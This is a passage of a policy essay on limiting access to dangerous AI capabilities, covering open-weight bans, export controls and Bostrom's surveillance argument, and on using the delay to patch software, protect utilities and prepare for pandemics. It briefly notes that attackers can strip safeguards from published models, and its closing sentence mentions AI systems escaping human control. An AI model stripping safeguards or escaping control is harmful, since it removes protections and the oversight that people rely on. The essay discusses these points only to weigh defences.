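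Restricted release subjects the developer's customers to monitoring, mostly at the developer's expense. It works only while comparable models are also restricted. If a foreign company offered the same capabilities to anonymous users or published its model's weights, attackers could avoid the identity checks.

### Open-weight models

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban would be hard to apply because it depends on how that capability is measured. If the threshold is a score on a written test like the one on which OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists, some open-weight model has probably reached it already. The threshold could instead be the ability to guide a novice through the work, but the 2026 trial with novices found no clear evidence that mid-2025 models could do so.

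Tests also have to be more demanding for open models than for closed ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that attackers can remove a published model's safeguards, so officials would have to judge it as if it had none. Few highly capable models might pass. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, look for options between fully open and fully closed release. Tech Policy Press carried a similar argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

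In the United States, much of the debate has been about Chinese models. Lawfare reports that one idea was to make companies liable for hosting them, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Anthropic also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

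Many of these companies profit from open models or from the chips that run them, but their objection has some merit. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and governments to build on Chinese models instead. An American ban would also face a constitutional challenge like those over encryption code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

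China may restrict its own AI models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national export-control list, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of any of the 40 had to start registering immediately, before the rules were final.

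*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds for large models, including 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Use through a website or online service would stay exempt. Since 10²⁶ FLOP is about 17 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, the leaderboard test could matter most. It is a frontier target in Toner's sense, because a model stops meeting it once ten better ones exist. A company might then be free to publish the weights, so the rule would delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than prevent it.

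Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' offensive cyber abilities. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. That view could keep models away from terrorists, but it could also lead China to keep the best hacking tools for itself.

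### Biological data

A developer can also make a model less dangerous by leaving information out of its training data. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public sequences of such viruses. Omitting data therefore works best when outsiders cannot easily get it.

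Limits on data could apply only to new experimental results showing which changes make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity, since it would be pointless to hide virus genomes that thousands of laboratories have already copied. Scientists could use the restricted results after an identity check, perhaps on a secure computer that does not allow downloads.

Laboratories, journals and databases would have to enforce the rule, and researchers would lose time, including those developing vaccines. A single country could largely defeat it by publishing equivalent results, but unusual experiments are expensive to repeat, so a limit on their data might last longer than one on ordinary sequences. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that existing rules against bioweapons proliferation may be increasing the danger. A rule on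 data would need careful drafting because it could do the same if it kept people who test AI models for dangerous knowledge from seeing the data they need.

### "Easy nukes"

All these proposals assume that there is still something to withhold, such as a chip, a file or an experimental result. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if there were nothing left to withhold.

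Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The government could try to keep the method secret by closing physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the method. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, punish possession severely and search homes, though fragments of glass would remain everywhere. Bostrom thinks it was only luck that real nuclear weapons were so much harder to make.

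His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

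- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment don't deter them, and he estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 to 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require, so each tenfold range is about equally likely. Halving their number is a change of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step. The risk therefore falls by about 10 percent if the possibilities span three steps, and by about 5 percent if they span six.

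That leaves policing that can stop nearly every attempt, and global institutions that can make every state do this policing. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

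The price does not account for mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would face about 8,000 false alarms daily. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such a system could also help a dictator stay in power permanently, and heavy-handed policing might create some of the extremists it was meant to catch.

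No country could be allowed to opt out of the surveillance. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. He says a dominant superpower could in theory impose the system on the rest. States seem unlikely to accept it voluntarily, since delegates in Geneva could not agree on whether an advisory group "should" write a report.

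Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not claim that governments should build this system. He presents his argument as one reason for more surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons that he mostly leaves aside. The argument is timely because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

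His argument is strongest where defence is impossible. Nobody can protect a city from a bomb already inside it, but people can filter air, wear masks and develop vaccines against a virus. By his own account, a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. For now he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

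### The case against extraordinary measures

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", object to much of this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for more extraordinary ones.

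| Measure | Acts before harm is shown? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | No, but developers must prepare for it | Yes, though only after misuse | No, if a legislature passes it |
| Ban on open-weight "virologists" | Yes | Yes, developers and researchers | No, if treaty and statute create it |
| June 2026 directive on Anthropic | Yes | Yes, the company and all its customers | Yes |
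| Universal surveillance | Yes | Yes, everyone | Depends on how it begins |

The table uses their criteria to rate measures they mostly did not discuss. They do call US chip controls modest, and they say voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that stricter measures would gain little, because they estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Epoch AI's measurement fits that estimate. To make the gap last, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then online access to capable ones, which means licensing. New technologies would bring the same demands again, so a response to one danger could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues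 give a partial answer, since they reject licensing for developers and draw their line at expert virology.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a policy that relies on one chokepoint can fail suddenly. A cheaper way to train models could make the policy useless, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

### Are a few months worth having?

Supporters of restriction can reply that a delay of a few months is valuable. Mozilla and others may have needed only a few weeks to fix their software, and defenders get another head start with each new model. If open models stay four months behind, defenders with early access can always search for flaws with a better tool than most attackers have.

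Supporters of stricter control can also point out that the gap will stay at a few months only if companies keep publishing weights. If Alibaba's decision becomes the norm and China adopts strict export rules, the gap could grow from months to years, unless someone steals a comparable model. Kapoor and Narayanan note that rival states can catch up within months on their own, but that helps a terrorist only if one of those states shares or publishes its model.

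This reply is correct about the estimate, but it doesn't remove Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about government power. Companies may stop publishing for commercial reasons, as some have, and then the longer delay restricts no one's liberty. If companies keep publishing, governments can lengthen the delay only through the kind of licensing that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

The value of a few months' delay also depends on the weapon. A software company can write and distribute a patch in that time, although many users install it late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take much longer. Short delays therefore help most against hacking and least against engineered pandemics, which are the main reason for wanting stricter controls.

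## Using the delay to build defences

A delay of a few months helps only if people use it to prepare. Toner calls the time before a new AI capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and by having researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices make a pathogen. Governments and firms would use the time to reduce the harm a capability could do once anyone can get it.

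Suppose a forecast gives defenders F months' warning before a capability first appears, the capability takes another L months to spread, and a defence takes D months to build and deploy. The defence is ready in time if

D ≤ F + L

Restricting access increases L, better forecasting increases F, and money and practice can reduce D. In 2025, Toner thought the warning about AI helping novices make known pathogens was already clear enough to act on. The trial with mid-2025 models found no clear effect, so defenders may have had useful time to prepare for that capability.

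*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the possible measures by where society can intervene once a capability exists and certain people have it. Society can make harmful use harder or riskier (avoid), stop an attempt from succeeding (defend), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy). The middle column below gives some of the paper's examples, and the last column applies the scheme to biology.

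| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Masks and clean air |
| Remedy | Backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Early detection, new vaccines |

Expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Halving all three would cut expected damage by seven-eighths. Restrictions on access mostly reduce the number of attempts, so they leave a lot of room to reduce the other two.

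### Repairing software

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

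Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629 that it knew of. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, though the ledger may not show every fix. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open, but many of the reports were recent, so the share fixed should rise.

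Maintainers also have to weed out bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the file-transfer program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for everything. Even valid reports can overwhelm maintainers if there are enough of them. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

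AI can both find software flaws and repair them. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and correctly patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic says business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers patched flaws faster than open-source projects did, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

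Adding engineers would therefore help more than adding reports. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested repairs (TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026)). In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, though National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary.

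Defence can still cost more than attack. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier, so why fixing them* (2026) reports an IBM and Red Hat estimate that repairing a hypothetical flaw in a common software component would cost $712.5 million across 285,000 business applications, or $2,500 per application. Repairing each application would thus cost about as much as developing one exploit, which an attacker could reuse against all of them.

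Defenders can save money by choosing which security flaws to fix first. Of roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That list may grow quickly if exploits stay this cheap.

### Hospitals and utilities

A town's water utility may have nobody who can use a powerful AI model or act on what it finds. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help over about six months, with priority for water and power operators, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. Part of that sum is access to OpenAI's own products, so the programme may cost the company much less. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, while the United States alone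 has around 50,000 community water systems. A pilot with an information-sharing centre for state and local governments will also give some of those governments hands-on help.

Some defences don't depend on finding every flaw. A hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, keep medical devices on a separate network, and store backups where an intruder can't reach them. This advice is old, and it works against both human hackers and AI models.

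Utilities can also prepare to run without their computers. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which worked regardless of how the hackers had got in. They restored supply within about six hours, although the control systems took far longer to repair. A more automated grid may not have enough people who can operate it by hand, unless its operator pays for training and drills.

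### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

Infected people shed viruses into sewers, sometimes before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children an extra vaccine dose, and no paralysis case followed. That test looked for a known virus, but to catch an engineered one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for new sequences that are becoming more common. This costs more, and the virus may make up only a tiny fraction of the material.

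Earlier detection gains a predictable amount of time. If cases double every d days, finding an outbreak when it is k times smaller gains

d × log₂ k

days. With a doubling time of three days, detecting an outbreak at one-tenth the size gains ten days, and at one-hundredth, 20 days. Clinics can gain time in the same way by sequencing samples from patients with unexplained severe pneumonia, as a London hospital has done in intensive care. But the gain is worth little if officials spend it arguing about whether the signal is real.

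Masks can slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the virus. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters last for years. Giving 50 million essential workers one each would cost $1.5 billion at an illustrative price of $30. Many workers would need help fitting them, because a respirator that leaks at the edges gives much less protection.

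Buildings can protect people who aren't wearing masks. In the standard Wells–Riley model of airborne infection, a person's chance of infection in a shared room is

P = 1 − e^(−x/v)

where x is the average number of infectious doses the person would breathe in with the present air supply, and v is how many times more clean air the room receives. If x is 0.2, the chance is 18 percent. Doubling the clean air reduces it to about 10 percent, and a fivefold increase reduces it to 4 percent. Fans, filters and ultraviolet lamps can all provide the equivalent of clean air. The model assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone talking face to face with a carrier.

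Evidence from real buildings is less consistent. In Italy's Marche region, researchers found at least 74 percent fewer coronavirus infections in classrooms with strong mechanical ventilation, but the schools that had it may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found only about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections on its main measure, a difference that could have been due to chance. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect one another elsewhere. Better air in a few places probably won't stop a pandemic, because if each carrier infects 2.5 others, the virus keeps spreading until measures prevent 60 percent of infections.

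### From 326 days to 100

Chinese scientists published the coronavirus sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Russia and China had already approved vaccines, but before large trials had shown that they worked.

Designing the vaccine took very little of this time. Moderna and US government scientists settled on their design within days and injected the first volunteer on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence was published. Pfizer began its large final trial on 27 July, and Britain authorised the vaccine 128 days later. That stage alone took longer than the whole process is supposed to take next time.

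The 100-day goal comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, and the G7 countries endorsed it in 2021. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for families of viruses in advance, and hospitals would keep trial networks ready. When a new virus appeared, developers would adapt a prototype and rely partly on its safety record. This approach is more plausible for a relative of a familiar virus than for a virus that an attacker has chosen because no good prototype exists. Factories would still have to produce billions of doses after authorisation.

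### Which defences would be ready?

Open-weight models have recently taken four months on average to match leading closed models, or four to seven months on cyber tasks. The table compares these delays with how long some defences take, not counting any advance warning.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within 4 months? | Within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal deadline for the most dangerous flaws | 3 days | Yes | Yes |
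| Median time to fully patch a flaw known to be under attack | 43 days | Yes | Yes |
| New flaw, from private report to installed repair | 3 to 5 months | Perhaps | Yes |
| Flaws in third-party software components | Half repaired in 358 days | 21 percent repaired | 34 percent repaired |
| Coronavirus vaccine, from sequence to authorisation | 326 days | No | No |
| Goal for the next pandemic vaccine | 100 days | Yes | Yes |

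The 43-day median comes from Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches. SecurityWeek reports that the figure was 32 days a year earlier, and that organisations patched only 26 percent of the flaws on the government's known-exploited list, down from 38 percent. The median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations patched, so it makes them look better prepared than they are.

The estimate of three to five months comes from the security firm Tuskira and is described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because a repair can break other software. The percentages for third-party components are based on the assumption that owners keep repairing them at a constant rate.

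Governments can shorten some of these times by order. In a June directive, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer others. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, but 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, according to CyberScoop. That period ends on 7 December 2026.

Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the open-source flaws that the company had reported. If open-weight models followed with the usual lag in cyber capability, some would have reached a similar level between August and November. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Early access has helped firms such as Mozilla, but the delay looks too short for much of the software that volunteers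 maintain.

Even a fast patch can come too late. In 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. That average has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so exploitation now typically begins before a patch exists. The average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit, but backups and separate networks are the main protection against those flaws.

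Comparing vaccine development times with the AI lag is a little misleading, because the lag starts when an AI capability appears, while work on a vaccine against a particular engineered virus can't start until someone has found the virus. Governments can use the lag to build the ability to make a vaccine in 100 days. But they adopted that goal more than five years ago and have not yet shown that they can meet it, so a few extra months before an AI model spreads would make little difference. Stockpiling masks is more realistic on that timescale.

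A late defence can still be useful. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year of use, even though the virus had spread worldwide before any were authorised. A late defence is much less useful against a single sudden attack, such as one that shuts down a power grid overnight.

### Who gets protected, and who pays

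People in poor countries may get these defences last. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a coronavirus vaccine, compared with more than half the world's population. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 is meant to give the organisation rapid access to 20 percent of participating manufacturers' vaccines, but left the details to a separate annex. Anthropic's June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, and OpenAI is starting with the United States. A software fix is easier to share than a vaccine because it costs almost nothing to copy, but it doesn't help a clinic whose computers are too old to run it.

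Helping poor countries also protects rich ones. A virus can cross borders before anyone detects it, and attackers can use a hacked computer in one country to reach targets in another.

Rich governments have often failed to pay for their own defences too. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress provided little of it. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had used the same technology. Officials get little credit for preventing an outbreak, so more warning may not lead to more spending. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

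The best reply to doubts about the cost is that most of these defences work whatever the source of the attack. Fixing a software flaw also stops human criminals from exploiting it, and cleaner air reduces ordinary flu. Governments would benefit even if fears about AI proved exaggerated, and they wouldn't need to identify an attacker or inspect a rival's laboratory. This is also why defences appeal to critics of strict AI controls, such as Kapoor and Narayanan. The argument is weaker for a vaccine against one virus, because an attacker can choose another.

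Rapid AI progress could overwhelm even well-funded defences. Toner concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". The threats could also make one another worse, for example if hackers disabled hospitals during an epidemic. Toner also does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because societies are used to dealing with people who misuse new tools but have never had to contain machines more capable than humans.
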